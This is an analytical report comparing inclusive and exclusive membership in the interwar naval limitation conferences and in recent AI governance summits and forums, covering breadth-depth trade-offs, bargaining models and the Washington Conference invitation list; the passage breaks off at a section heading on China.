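# Inclusive versus exclusive membership in naval conferences and AI governance forums

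## The forums compared and the terms used to compare them

An inclusive international forum admits most of the parties its rules would affect, up to every state in the world, while an exclusive one admits only the few whose agreement its organisers think they need. Governments have used both to try to restrain dangerous technologies. Between 1921 and 1936, a handful of naval powers met in Washington, Geneva and London to limit warships. Since 2023, governments and companies have negotiated over artificial intelligence in forums of very different sizes, from the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, to the United Nations, which includes nearly every state.

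The naval conferences began as an attempt to stop a battleship race among Britain, the United States and Japan, which had won the First World War on the same side but were building against one another within three years of the armistice. Salmond (1922), New Zealand's delegate at Washington, reported in *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments* that Britain was preparing to build four ships of nearly 50,000 tons at about £10 million each. The United States had fifteen capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) under construction, and Japan was building, or ready to build, fourteen. Each ship began to go out of date as soon as a rival built a better one, so the spending had no natural end, and Salmond thought the main purpose of the resulting treaty was financial. The treaty capped battle fleets and aircraft carriers but not the number of auxiliary ships (cruisers, destroyers and submarines).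 The later conferences were mostly attempts to fill that gap and then to replace the treaties before they expired.

The AI forums deal with the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and with rules for those who build and use it. The first AI summit was held at Bletchley Park in England to discuss how "internationally coordinated action" could reduce those risks, according to the UK government's *About the AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The agenda is wider than the naval one. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four jobs for international AI bodies: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing the benefits with poorer countries, and protecting collective security. Only the last closely resembles the naval delegates' work. Governments owned the battleships, but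 private companies build most frontier models, so some companies have made international commitments in their own names.

| Forum or agreement | Date | Invited or attending | Signatories | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Conference | Nov 1921 – Feb 1922 | 9 states attended | 5 (naval treaty) | Binding treaty |
| Geneva Naval Conference | June – Aug 1927 | 5 including the host; 3 attended | 0 | No treaty |
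| London Naval Conference | 1930 | 5 states attended | 5, of which 3 took on the main limits on auxiliary ships | Binding treaty |
| Second London Naval Conference | Dec 1935 – March 1936 | 5 states attended; 1 walked out | 3 | Binding treaty |
| Bletchley AI Safety Summit | Nov 2023 | 28 states and the EU | 28 states and the EU | Non-binding declaration |
| AI Seoul Summit | May 2024 | At least 28 states and the EU | Leaders: 10 states and the EU; ministers: 27 and the EU | Two non-binding texts |
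| Paris AI Action Summit | Feb 2025 | Over 100 countries | More than 60 | Non-binding statement |
| New Delhi AI Impact Summit | Feb 2026 | Over 100 countries | About 90 states and organisations | Non-binding declaration |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | Companies only | 16 companies at launch, 20 later | Voluntary pledges |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | 2023 | 7 states and the EU | 7 states and the EU | Non-binding principles and code of conduct |
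| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | July 2026 | Open to all 193 UN members | None | Discussion, with no text to sign |

Published counts of the same meeting often disagree. The American magazine Time counted "eleven nations" at the opening of the 1935 conference because it listed Britain, India and five self-governing dominions separately. The figures above count the British Empire as one power, which reduces the total to five. For Bletchley, the UK government (2023) announced 28 countries plus the European Union, whereas Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, counts 28 including the EU. The figures above use the host's count. Counting people would give another figure, since Bletchley's organisers planned for only about 100 attendees, including ministers, chief executives and academics, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited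 to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023).

### Breadth, signatures and legitimacy

Breadth means how many states or companies a forum admits and how varied they are. The number alone can mislead. 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021) notes that the nine powers at Washington were generally victors in the war. The exception was the Netherlands, which had stayed neutral, so even the wider of the two groups that met there included none of the defeated states. The G7 later opened its Hiroshima Process to a Friends Group, which had 54 states and the EU by mid-2025. That is nearly twice the Bletchley total, but Natorski describes the states that join such groups as like-minded, while Bletchley included both the United States and China. Judged by variety, Bletchley is arguably the broader of the two.

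An invitee is a state or company that was asked to take part, an attendee is one that came, and a signatory is one that accepted the text. These lists can differ greatly. President Coolidge (1927), in *Special Message to Congress on Naval Armament Limitation Negotiations*, announced that he was inviting Britain, France, Italy and Japan to negotiate at Geneva. France and Italy declined, and the United States, Britain and Japan talked for six weeks without signing a treaty. Counting the United States, the conference had five members by invitation, three by attendance and none by signature. Governments usually endorse declarations without formally signing them, so "signatory" here includes any government that put its name to a declaration. One group of attendees can also produce several lists of signatories. On the second day at Bletchley, ten of the governments and the EU, but not China, joined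 leading AI companies in backing a separate statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023).

An outsider is a state or company that could affect the outcome but that the agreement does not bind. A state can sign a treaty and still be an outsider to part of it. Five powers signed the London treaty of 1930, but Article 24 confined the rights and obligations of Part III, which contained the main limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines, to the United States, the British Commonwealth and Japan (*International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, as reproduced by NavWeaps). France and Italy, the other two signatories, were therefore outsiders to that part. The negotiators were worried enough about outsiders to include Article 21, which let a party exceed its tonnage if building by a power outside Part III materially affected that party's security.

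Terms are uniform when every party takes on the same obligation, and differentiated when the obligations vary from party to party. The main terms of the Washington treaty were differentiated. Its final limits on total capital ship tonnage were 525,000 tons each for the British Empire and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The 1936 treaty was mostly uniform. It barred every party from building a capital ship of more than 35,000 tons and let each government decide its total fleet size. The 1930 treaty mixed the two kinds of terms, with one size limit for nearly all submarines and separate cruiser quotas for three navies.

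Uniform terms can affect parties very unequally, even though they look fairer. In 1935, Japan asked for the same upper limit as Britain and the United States. The head of the American delegation objected in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* (Davis, 1936) that equal fleets would give Japan naval superiority, because the three countries differed in their needs and vulnerability. He was defending his own side's larger quota, but his argument applies to any equal limit on parties who start from different positions.

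Legitimacy is acceptance that a forum has the right to set rules. People may grant it because of who took part or because of what the forum achieves, so a small group that delivers results may have more of it than a large assembly that does not. Broad participation cannot itself be the proof of legitimacy, because the claim that wide membership brings legitimacy would then be true by definition and untestable. Better evidence is whether those left out later join or comply, whether members carry out what they endorsed, and whether dissatisfied states set up alternatives. China announced a Global AI Governance Initiative a few weeks before Bletchley, and Natorski notes that it has been interpreted as a response to Western-led efforts. If that reading is right, the initiative is evidence against the legitimacy of those efforts.

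### A four-question test of strength

Strength of terms is how far an agreement constrains its parties. Four questions give a rough measure of it. Is the agreement legally binding? Does it set a measurable limit? Does it set a deadline? Can anyone check compliance? An invented clause shows how they work:

> From 1 January 2030 each party shall allow no data centre on its territory to draw more than 500 megawatts, and shall admit inspectors from the other parties once a year.

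Suppose that this stands in a treaty which the parties have ratified. It is binding, because they have accepted a duty under international law. The figure of 500 megawatts makes it measurable, and 1 January 2030 is the deadline. It is checkable because inspectors can come and read a meter. All four answers are yes. Now suppose that the negotiators cannot agree, and settle for a declaration instead:

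> The parties intend to work towards responsible levels of power use in data centres.

The subject is the same, but the answer to all four questions is now no. This promise can't be broken, because no one could say what would count as a violation.

Most real texts fall somewhere in between. If a company copied the first clause into a voluntary pledge, the pledge would keep the number and the date but not the legal duty. A treaty that obliged its parties to "promote responsible power use" would be binding but would require almost nothing. Keeping the four answers separate is therefore more useful than adding them up into a score, particularly since one answer can affect another, as when a limit cannot be checked because nobody can measure it.

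Whether an agreement is binding is usually the easiest question to answer, and the verbs are a good clue. In the Washington treaty, published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1924), the powers "agree to limit their respective naval armament". In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments "affirm" that AI should be safe. Measurement is harder than it appears. A limit of 35,000 tons means little until the parties agree how to weigh a ship. The 1936 treaty, as reproduced in NavWeaps's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, defines the weight as that of the vessel fully manned and equipped for sea but without fuel or reserve feed water. Without a shared definition, two navies that counted fuel differently could have built quite different ships under the same limit.

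Governments can check on each other without inspectors. The same treaty required each party to send the others the particulars of every major warship, including its displacement, dimensions, designed speed and guns, at least four months before laying the keel. This counts as a partial yes for checking, because the other parties would know what to look for and when, but a government could still lie about the figures.

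A clause can pass all four questions and still leave much unregulated. The Washington treaty's limits on capital ships passed, but every signatory could still build as many cruisers and submarines as it liked. Salmond also regretted that the treaty restricted battleships but not aircraft, which he expected to become the battleship's most formidable enemy. The test therefore has to include a note of what each agreement covers, because otherwise a strict rule about something minor would outrank a moderate rule about the main danger.

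### The claim and what would count against it

This report tests the claim that a forum gains legitimacy but loses strength as it admits more states or companies. Legitimacy is how much of the world accepts the forum's right to make rules, and strength is how much those rules constrain the parties to them. The usual reason given for the loss of strength is that a larger and more varied group can agree on less.

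In 1927, the League of Nations was preparing a general disarmament conference, which twenty or more governments had been discussing for over six months. Coolidge argued in a memorandum to the other naval powers that there would be little prospect of progress if every step had to wait for "acceptance by all the world of a comprehensive plan", whereas "a limited group of powers" could deal with navies at once. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) similarly expect the deepest cooperation on AI among like-minded allies, and narrower common ground when a broader range of countries takes part. But they also argue that AI standards bodies need to include more participants, especially from poorer countries, if their standards are to have legitimacy. The Carnegie Endowment would leave some tasks to universal bodies and others to narrow coalitions.

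The League's talks involved many states and covered armies, navies and air forces together, and several governments refused to limit one without the others. Coolidge expected deadlock from the size of the agenda at least as much as from the number of delegations. This complicates the whole comparison, because large forums tend to take on large agendas, and a weak text from a large meeting may result from either the number of members or the size of the agenda.

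A wide agreement with strong terms would count against the claim, and so would a small agreement with weak terms. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is a possible example of the first. The Council's 46 members drafted it with observers and other states, and it is legally binding, though that answers only one of the four questions. Examples of the second are easier to find. Only three parties took part in the 1927 Geneva conference. The U.S. Naval Institute's *From August 1 to September 1* (1927) printed their joint statement in full, which records provisional agreement on destroyers and submarines and then deadlock over cruisers. The G7 is nearly as small, and its Hiroshima code of conduct is voluntary. Neither case refutes a claim about tendencies, but together they make it hard to believe that small membership is enough to produce strong terms.

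Every binding treaty in the table is naval and had five or fewer signatories, while the AI texts are non-binding whether seven governments support them or ninety. Comparing the two eras directly would therefore attribute to small membership a difference that may come from the technology, the period or the governments involved. Comparisons within each era, as the naval group shrank and the AI summits grew, are safer evidence.

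The last kind of counter-example is a wide agreement that some of its own members do not accept. According to the Carnegie Endowment, all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific agency, adopted its recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. Yet Natorski recounts that Russia and Iran had tried to obstruct the negotiations. The United States rejoined UNESCO in July 2023 but had still not adopted the text by March 2024.

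## Why more members can weaken an agreement, and when they do not

The case for small forums depends on the terms being the same for every member and on no government having to accept a text it dislikes. Both conditions often hold in international negotiations, and together they let the least willing party set the terms of any agreement that includes it. Suppose that several governments are negotiating an equal cut in their fleets, and one will cut no more than 10 ships. If the draft requires 20, that government will not sign. The others can either go ahead without it or lower the figure to 10 for everyone, including those that would have accepted 20.

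Political scientists call this the trade-off between breadth and depth. Depth is similar to strength of terms, but it means how far members must depart from what they would have done anyway. An agreement could pass all four tests of strength and still be shallow if it held states to a limit they already met.

### Five states and one common limit

Five states, A to E, are negotiating arms cuts. A would accept a cut of at most 50 units, B and C 40 each, D 20 and E 10. The total cut depends on which states take part and whether all must cut by the same amount.

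| Members | Cut by each member, uniform terms | Total cut, uniform terms | Total cut, differentiated terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A, B | 40 | 80 | 90 |
| A, B, C | 40 | 120 | 130 |
| A, B, C, D | 20 | 80 | 150 |
| All five | 10 | 50 | 160 |

Under uniform terms, A, B and C agree to cut 40 each, for a total of 120. If D joins, the common figure falls to 20 and the total to 80. If E joins as well, all five cut 10 each, and their total of 50 is no more than A would have cut alone. Adding C did no harm, because C is as willing as B. The damage comes from admitting a less willing state, and a larger group is more likely to contain one.

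Under differentiated terms each state cuts as much as it will accept, and the five together cut 160. No one has to lower A's figure to obtain E's signature. Real negotiators would probably fall short of this best possible result. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) describes two of the obstacles. A distribution problem arises when several agreements are possible and the parties prefer different ones. Here A has to cut five times as much as E, and every state has a reason to understate how large a cut it would accept. An enforcement problem arises when a party can gain by cheating, for example by rebuilding quietly after the others have cut.

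So far the example assumes that states left out of the agreement carry on as before, but they may instead take advantage of it. If D and E each build 15 extra units while A, B and C are cutting, the net reduction is 90, still more than the 50 that all five would achieve under uniform terms. If D and E each build 35 extra, the net reduction falls to 50, the same as under the five-state agreement. Above 35, the five-state agreement would be better. The break-even point may come sooner in practice, since A, B and C might stop cutting once they saw D and E building. Koremenos and colleagues give a similar reason for admitting more states to an institution: those left out might evade or undermine its rules.

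### Starting small and adding members later

In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) argued that an organisation that starts with a few committed states and grows later tends to reach deeper cooperation than one that starts with many.

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, illustrates the original model's reasoning with eleven states that pollute the same body of water, ranked from the one that wants the least pollution to the one that wants the most. Members vote on a single level for everyone, and under majority rule the middle member's preference wins. If all eleven join, that is the sixth state's preference. If only the five that want the least pollution join at first, it is the third state's, so the rule is stricter. The original model requires a two-thirds majority, but Gilligan says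 this makes no difference to the main point. The founders then admit other states as they become willing to accept less pollution. If the sixth state wants the same level as the third by the time it joins, the middle preference does not change, and the organisation grows without relaxing its rule.

This argument holds only if a single policy applies to all members and those who lose the vote obey it. The latecomers' preferences must also move towards the founders', or the organisation will stay small. Meanwhile, the excluded states make no pollution cuts, so the founders' stricter rule may still leave the water dirtier than a weaker rule that covered every state.

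Gilligan doubts that voting describes treaty-making well, because a state that loses a vote on a treaty can refuse to sign, while a district that loses a vote in a national parliament must still follow the law. But he does not think voting causes the trade-off. He points to another model, by London, Slantchev and Stone, in which a dominant state asks every member to contribute the same percentage of its national income to a shared benefit. Small states are unwilling to pay as large a percentage as big ones, so including them lowers the percentage for everyone. Nobody votes in that model, yet the trade-off still appears. Both models do require all members to adopt an identical policy.

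### Gilligan's bargaining model

Gilligan therefore built a model that lets members accept different limits. Each state i chooses a level xᵢ of some activity that harms the others, such as pollution. It has a preferred level zᵢ for itself and would like everyone else's to be zero. Its welfare is

Uᵢ = −(xᵢ − zᵢ)² − Σ xⱼ²

where the sum runs over all the other states. The first term is the cost of departing from its own preferred level, and the second is the harm it suffers from the rest. Because the terms are squared, the first units that a heavy polluter cuts bring its neighbours more relief than the same cut by a light polluter. Without a treaty, every state chooses its own preferred level, and all of them could do better by trading cuts.

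In each round of bargaining, a randomly chosen state proposes a treaty that names the states invited and sets a separate limit for each. If any of them refuses, the round ends without a treaty and a proposer is again chosen at random. Once all of them accept, the members watch one another and punish a cheat by returning to their pre-treaty levels for a fixed period. The proposer wants the best deal for itself, so it offers each of the others just enough to make signing and complying worthwhile.

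In the simplest case, where persuading states to sign is harder than keeping them honest, the limits are

proposer: z₁ / (1 + Λ)

any other member j: λⱼzⱼ / (1 + Λ)

Here λⱼ measures how hard state j is to satisfy, and Λ is the sum of those values over all members except the proposer. A reluctant state has a high λ, so it gets a generous limit. If every member had to accept the same limit, that limit would be a weighted average of their preferred levels, and adding a heavy polluter would usually raise it.

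Gilligan proves that adding a state never loosens the limits on the invited members and may tighten them. When a reluctant state agrees to cut even slightly, the existing members become better off than they needed to be in order to sign. The proposer can therefore ask them for deeper cuts. Each of those cuts also benefits the other members, which makes room for further cuts. The proposer may loosen its own limit, but not by enough to cancel the gain.

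Gilligan's numerical example has four states that would each emit 1 unit without a treaty and a fifth that would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among the first four reduces the world total to 3.47. When the fifth state joins, the total falls to 2.18, and the limit for each of the three clean states that did not write the proposal drops from 0.33 to 0.11. The published figures omit the 1 in the denominators of his formulas. Restoring it gives totals of 3.00 and 1.44, so the larger treaty is still deeper.

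The model's weak point is its rule that one refusal blocks the whole treaty. The fifth state would be better off outside, benefiting from the other four's cuts while making none. It signs only because its refusal would leave all five without a treaty and force them to negotiate again. Gilligan acknowledges this as a limitation, since real treaties usually come into force without every relevant state. In the example of A to E, D and E would likewise be signing a differentiated agreement when they could have stayed out and kept building. The model also assumes that states know one another's preferences, which makes agreement easier than it would be among governments that bluff.

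Some history fits the model. Gilligan notes that the founders of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) in 1947 invited states widely, rather than excluding protectionist ones for fear of weaker terms. India, among the most protectionist countries in the world, joined in 1948. The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer came into force in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82% of world consumption of the main chemicals. Neither agreement required identical policies. European monetary union did require them, because countries with a common currency share one money supply, and governments argued at length over whether a "hard core" should go ahead without the rest.

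The naval ratios set different terms for different countries, the kind of arrangement Gilligan has in mind. He also accepts that the whole purpose of some agreements is a single policy. A shared technical standard, for example, would be of little use if each country had its own version.

An agreement can let targets differ and still be weak. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, each country chooses its own target. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, cite it as a case of depth given up for breadth. Negotiators expected the US Senate to reject a demanding treaty, so they settled for a system of pledges and reviews with few legal duties, which the president could approve alone. This concession to the United States reduced the demands on every country. Of the four elements of strength, a numerical limit may be the easiest to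 vary between parties. Legal force is more likely to be the same for everyone, although the earlier Kyoto Protocol set binding targets only for a listed group of countries.

### Evidence from environmental and trade agreements

If strong terms drive states away, treaties with strong terms should have fewer members. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, using 211 global environmental treaties and protocols. All were open to every country, so each had the same pool of possible members. The researchers read the texts, recorded whether each contained certain features, and counted the ratifications each had received by 2006, which ranged from 1 to 180. They controlled for the treaty's subject and how long it had been open.

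| Feature of the treaty | Estimated change in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | −30% |
| Monitoring | +6% (not statistically significant) |
| Enforcement | +6% (not statistically significant) |
| Dispute settlement | +29% |
| Assistance open to all members | +79% |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% |
| Its own secretariat | −34% |

Bernauer and colleagues expected numerical targets, monitoring and enforcement to deter states from joining, but only numerical targets reduced membership. Monitoring and enforcement had no clear effect. They could not rule out that this was because such provisions are mostly nominal in environmental treaties and governments know it. The secretariat result surprised them because they had expected a treaty's own staff to attract members. They suggest that treaties that create a new secretariat may also be more ambitious.

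The very large figure for assistance to developing countries needs caution because negotiators are most likely to offer such help in treaties that need both rich and poor members, and some of those treaties would have attracted many members anyway. Still, the Montreal Protocol combined numerical targets with monitoring, enforcement and a fund for developing countries, and 164 countries had ratified it by 2006. Payment seems to be another way to avoid the trade-off, because it persuades the least willing party to accept stricter terms, so the terms need not be weakened for everyone.

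This study offers more evidence about joining agreements than about negotiating them, because it begins when the text is finished. It therefore omits failed talks and problems that states never negotiated over. According to the study, its results probably underestimate how much specific targets deter states, because negotiators may already have watered down the texts to attract members. Every agreement in the sample is a treaty, so the results cannot show how many more governments would have signed a non-binding declaration.

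Two of the same researchers, Spilker and Koubi, reached a less encouraging result with a different design. They followed the ratification decisions of 162 countries on 220 environmental agreements between 1950 and 2000, and found that treaties they classed as "hard" did deter ratification. Countries whose legislatures had to approve a treaty by more than a simple majority were also less likely to ratify. The environmental evidence is therefore mixed on whether demanding terms as a whole reduce membership, though both studies found that some such terms do.

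Chacha and Nussipov (2021), in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, come closer to testing whether larger groups negotiate weaker terms. Across 234 trade agreements, they found evidence of a trade-off between size and depth in a group's first agreement, but not in later agreements that built on it. They suggest that large groups start with more varied preferences, and that the first agreement teaches members enough about one another to make deeper commitments later. They also found no trade-off when a regional bloc made a deal with an outside party. The bloc's own institutions had already narrowed its members' differences, so the talks were more like those between two countries.

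These findings qualify the advice to start with a small group and enlarge it. A broad but shallow first agreement may also lead to a deeper one among the same members. We can't assume this would happen everywhere, because groups that conclude a second agreement may be the ones that got on well from the start.

A larger membership can also slow an agreement without weakening it. Cihon and colleagues compare two rounds of tariff talks under GATT. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on a 26% cut. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut, though they had four decades of earlier agreements behind them. For a technology that changes as fast as AI, a delay of several years could matter as much as a weaker agreement.

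### Few members or similar members

Governments choose their partners, but the arguments above treat group size as if it were random. If governments choose partners who already agree with them, small groups will tend to reach agreement easily, and observers will attribute this to the groups' size rather than to the members' existing agreement.

The example of A to E shows how large the error could be. Under uniform terms, A, B and C cut 120. A, D and E, also three states, would cut only 10 each, or 30 in total. Five states each willing to cut 40 would cut 200. In these comparisons, the similarity of the members matters far more than their number.

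There is good evidence that governments select members in this way. In *The forces of attraction*, Davis and Pratt (2020) studied membership of 231 international economic organisations from 1949 to 2014. They excluded universal bodies that admit any state, and states outside the area of a regional body, to focus on cases where members had a real choice. They measured a possible member's geopolitical alignment with the others by its alliances and United Nations votes, and the economic case for joining by its trade with them. Both mattered, and when they estimated the relative weight of the two, alignment accounted for 44% of membership decisions. That is a high figure for organisations whose official business is economic, and one might expect alignment to matter at least as much in security forums.

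The political scientist Christina Davis argues in *Who Joins the Club?* (2025) that governments often keep admission rules vague so that they can favour allies. Allies get in faster and on easier terms than rivals. Japan and South Korea had help entering GATT because they were Cold War allies of the United States, while the Soviet Union and China stayed outside the trade system for more than fifty years.

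Choosing members by friendship can also produce weak terms, because a loyal ally may still be unwilling to do much about the issue the agreement covers. According to Davis and Pratt, the United States encouraged other GATT members to admit Japan without requiring it to remove substantial trade barriers. Turkey became a founding member of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, in 1961, despite having little to contribute to economic coordination. Christina Davis adds that organisations often become less effective because they expand too far as members bring in their friends. In such cases, wider membership weakens an institution because members relax the entry requirements, even if they leave the other rules unchanged.

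Similarity among members has to mean wanting similar things on the issue being negotiated, because two allies may disagree about how much to limit battleships or AI models, while two rivals may both want to stop an expensive race. Small groups that include rivals are especially useful as evidence, since what they achieve cannot be attributed to friendship.

### Predictions for the naval and AI records

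These studies lead to different expectations about the naval and AI records, although none deals with warships or AI models. None measures legitimacy either, which separate research on public acceptance addresses.

| If this is right | The naval record should show | The AI record should show |
|---|---|---|
| The least willing party sets uniform terms | Common limits that are looser when a reluctant power takes part | Declarations that weaken when a reluctant government joins, whatever the total number |
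| Differentiated terms avoid the trade-off | Quotas that keep reluctant powers in without loosening the limits on others | Stronger texts where leading AI states accept duties that others do not |
| Outsiders can undo a small agreement | Members seeking escape clauses or abandoning limits when an outsider builds | Small groups avoiding costly promises while a capable rival stays outside |
| Similar members agree more easily | Rivals failing to agree even in small groups | Stronger terms among like-minded governments than in mixed forums |
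| First agreements prepare the way for deeper ones | Later treaties among the same powers that limit more types of ship | Later summits that go further than Bletchley did |

Departures are an especially good test because two of these explanations imply opposite outcomes. Japan walked out of the Second London Naval Conference, leaving fewer governments to satisfy. If Japan, as the least willing party, had been holding the others back, the terms should have become stricter after it left. If the others were more worried about what an outsider might build, the terms should have become looser. The same test applies when a leading AI power declines to sign at an AI summit.

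The trade-off is harder to detect in the AI summits, because a declaration that already fails all four tests of strength cannot score lower when more governments join. Further weakening would appear only in the subjects the text covers or in how directly it names the risks.

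## Who was invited to the Washington and London naval conferences

Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, drew up the invitation list for the Washington conference over about three months in 1921. The State Department's *List of Papers*, an index to its published diplomatic record for that year, dates each step. On 8 July, Hughes asked American diplomats in London, Paris, Rome and Tokyo to find out whether those governments would attend a conference on limiting arms. Those four countries and the United States were already grouped as the Principal Allied and Associated Powers, the leading victors of the First World War. Congress's naval spending act of 12 July authorised President Harding to call a conference but named only Britain and Japan as invitees.

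Also on 8 July, the American ambassador in London reported that Britain wanted a conference on the Pacific and the Far East. The prime minister, David Lloyd George, was about to face questions in Parliament on the region and needed a quick reply. The next day, Hughes offered to combine the two subjects and invite China. Britain agreed, but then pressed for a preliminary meeting on the Pacific, where British, American and Japanese representatives would prepare the agenda. It first proposed holding this meeting in London, and later at Bar Harbor, Maine. Hughes objected that the meeting would amount to a separate conference, and by 2 August the British had dropped the idea.

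Japan welcomed talks on arms but hesitated to discuss the Far East. Hattori (2021), in *The Washington Conference and East Asia, 1921-1922*, quotes the Japanese foreign minister's fear that other powers would interfere in Japan's policy towards China and Siberia. Hughes wrote in a telegram of 13 July that the press knew everyone else had accepted, so staying out would almost surely turn opinion against Japan. Japan accepted in late July and asked the Americans to keep off the agenda any problem that concerned only particular powers and anything that could be regarded as an accomplished fact.

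| Power | First American inquiry | Formal invitation | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, France, Italy, Japan | 8 July | 11 August | Arms and the Far East |
| China | 10 July | 11 August | Far East only |
| Belgium, Netherlands | 3 September, to the four main powers for their consent | 4 October | Far East only |
| Portugal | 27 September, to the four main powers for their consent | 4 October | Far East only |

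Accounts differ on when the United States sent the last three invitations, to Belgium, the Netherlands and Portugal. Hattori writes that it approached all eight governments between July and September, but the American record dates these three invitations to 4 October, and a cable of that day in the Waikato Times' *Washington Conference* (1921) supports that date. The earlier dates probably reflect informal promises. By 13 July Belgium had asked for a place, and a cable of 22 July in *The Washington Conference* on Papers Past, New Zealand's archive of old newspapers, reported that Hughes had told all three countries there would be "no difficulty" about representing them when the talks affected their interests.

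### One conference with two tables

Salmond explains that a committee of the five great powers prepared the naval treaty, while a committee of all nine powers dealt with the Pacific and the Far East. This division was already present in the invitations. Willoughby (1922) prints both versions in *China at the Conference*, and the one sent to China omits the paragraph on arms and covers only the Far Eastern discussions. Willoughby was an American political scientist who advised the Chinese delegation, so he had access to its confidential records and some reason to defend it.

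Fleet size only partly explains which countries were invited to the naval talks. The United States, Britain and Japan were the only major naval powers left after the war, according to 1914-1918-online, and France and Italy were included because Britain feared being the only European country under a naval treaty. Spain also asked to attend, but an American official replied on 16 July that invitations were limited to the four Principal Allied Powers, a criterion based on wartime rank rather than fleet size. Belgium received much the same reply about the arms talks two days later.

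Salmond gives the criterion for the wider group of participants as "territorial interests in the Pacific". That fits the Netherlands, which ruled the East Indies, and Portugal, which held Macau and part of Timor, but Belgium had no territory there. A September cable in Papers Past based Belgium's claim to attend on railway interests in the Far East. A better description of the criterion is that each government other than China's had something to lose in China or the Pacific. All eight enjoyed privileges in China, according to 1914-1918-online, and China attended because most of the discussion was about China.

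Not every government at the wider conference took part in everything negotiated there or nearby. While the conference was meeting, the United States, Britain, Japan and France signed a separate treaty to respect one another's Pacific islands. The Netherlands was not a party, although it had larger island possessions than some of the signatories. In February 1922 the State Department sent it a note promising to respect its rights too. This was an easy way to reassure the Dutch without giving them a say in the treaty.

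### The British dominions and India

Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Africa and India were all represented at Washington, but none received its own invitation. Papers Past's *A Date Fixed*, a cable from August 1921, reported that the Americans wanted "the fewest possible participants" and expected dominion delegates to come as part of the British delegation. But on 29 August Hughes told London that the delegation should be large enough to represent the dominions in practice.

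Britain sent seven delegates. Three had authority to act for the whole empire, and the other four acted only for Canada, Australia, New Zealand and India respectively. South Africa sent no delegate, so Arthur Balfour, the head of the delegation, signed every treaty twice, once for Britain or the empire and once for South Africa. India had a delegate although it did not govern itself, and self-governing Newfoundland had none. Salmond, a dominion delegate, concluded that a seat in the delegation was not evidence of independent status.

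Dominion delegates could speak in the committees, and the British Empire's seven delegates met privately twenty-five times to settle a common position. But when the conference needed a yes or no, Balfour answered for all of them. The dominions never voted separately, and Salmond believed that Britain's three general delegates could have bound the whole empire even if a dominion had refused to sign. The League of Nations, by contrast, admitted the self-governing dominions as separate members. The Washington arrangement let more governments take part without increasing the number that had to consent to a treaty, but it worked only because the dominions accepted that London could overrule them.

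### Germany and Russia

Germany met neither test. The Versailles Treaty of 1919 had reduced its navy to a handful of old battleships and banned it from having submarines. The treaty also took away its Pacific islands and its leased territory in China. Germany would probably have been left out anyway, because Hughes drew his first list from the wartime coalition that had defeated it.

The case for leaving out Russia was much weaker. Revolution and civil war had ruined its navy, which might justify excluding it from the talks on fleets, but it had a long Pacific coast and Japanese troops were still occupying part of Siberia. Hughes's telegram of 13 July listed the "integrity of Russia" among the subjects he wanted to discuss. The tentative American agenda, as read into the Australian record in Hansard's *House of Representatives* (1921), placed Siberia under headings similar to those for China,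 including territorial integrity and railways, but Russia, unlike China, had no seat for that discussion.

The Soviet foreign minister, Chicherin, protested on 19 July to the six governments then involved. He objected in particular to a report that the powers would look after Russia's interests themselves and might later invite a new Russian government to accept their decisions. He took this to mean that they were excluding the revolutionary government rather than the country. He declared that any decisions would be "null and of no effect" for Russia, which would keep complete freedom of action. He welcomed the aim of disarmament, though he doubted that anyone could guarantee it, and warned that exclusion would force Russia to ignore whatever the conference decided. His government repeated the protest on 2 November, ten days before the conference opened.

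The Far Eastern Republic, a buffer state in eastern Siberia that Soviet Russia had recognised, also asked for a seat. As the Waikato Times reported in *Later* (1921), Hughes answered that there was no single recognised Russian government, so the conference as a whole would protect Russian interests as a "moral trusteeship". The republic sent an unofficial delegation to Washington anyway and published a history for American readers that accused Japanese troops of murder and plunder. A rival anti-Bolshevik government in Vladivostok also sent a delegation, but neither delegation could take part in the negotiations.

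Hughes's argument had some force because there were two competing Russian delegations. But China was also divided. Sun Yat-sen's rival government in Canton denied that the Beijing government had any right to send delegates, and asked to be represented itself. The Americans dealt with Beijing, and China got its seat. Admission therefore depended on whether the host recognised one of the competing governments, not on whether the country was divided.

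Hattori's account also suggests a practical motive for not inviting the Soviet government. On 8 September, Hughes told the Japanese ambassador, Kijuro Shidehara, that the powers "must act as trustees of Russian property" until Russia had a legitimate government. He was probably thinking mainly of the Chinese Eastern Railway, a Russian-built line across Manchuria that an inter-Allied board under an American engineer was helping to run. Hughes wanted to strengthen that board. Inviting the Soviet government would have brought in a claimant to the railway, though Hattori does not show that this was the deciding reason.

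The trustees could not agree on what to do with the railway. Japan feared that a stronger board would extend American influence in Manchuria, and the conference closed without a plan. International management ended later in 1922. Russia's absence from the conference made little immediate difference to the negotiations on warships because it had so few important ones, but in 1924 the Soviet Union took joint control of the railway with China.

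### What China gained from its seat

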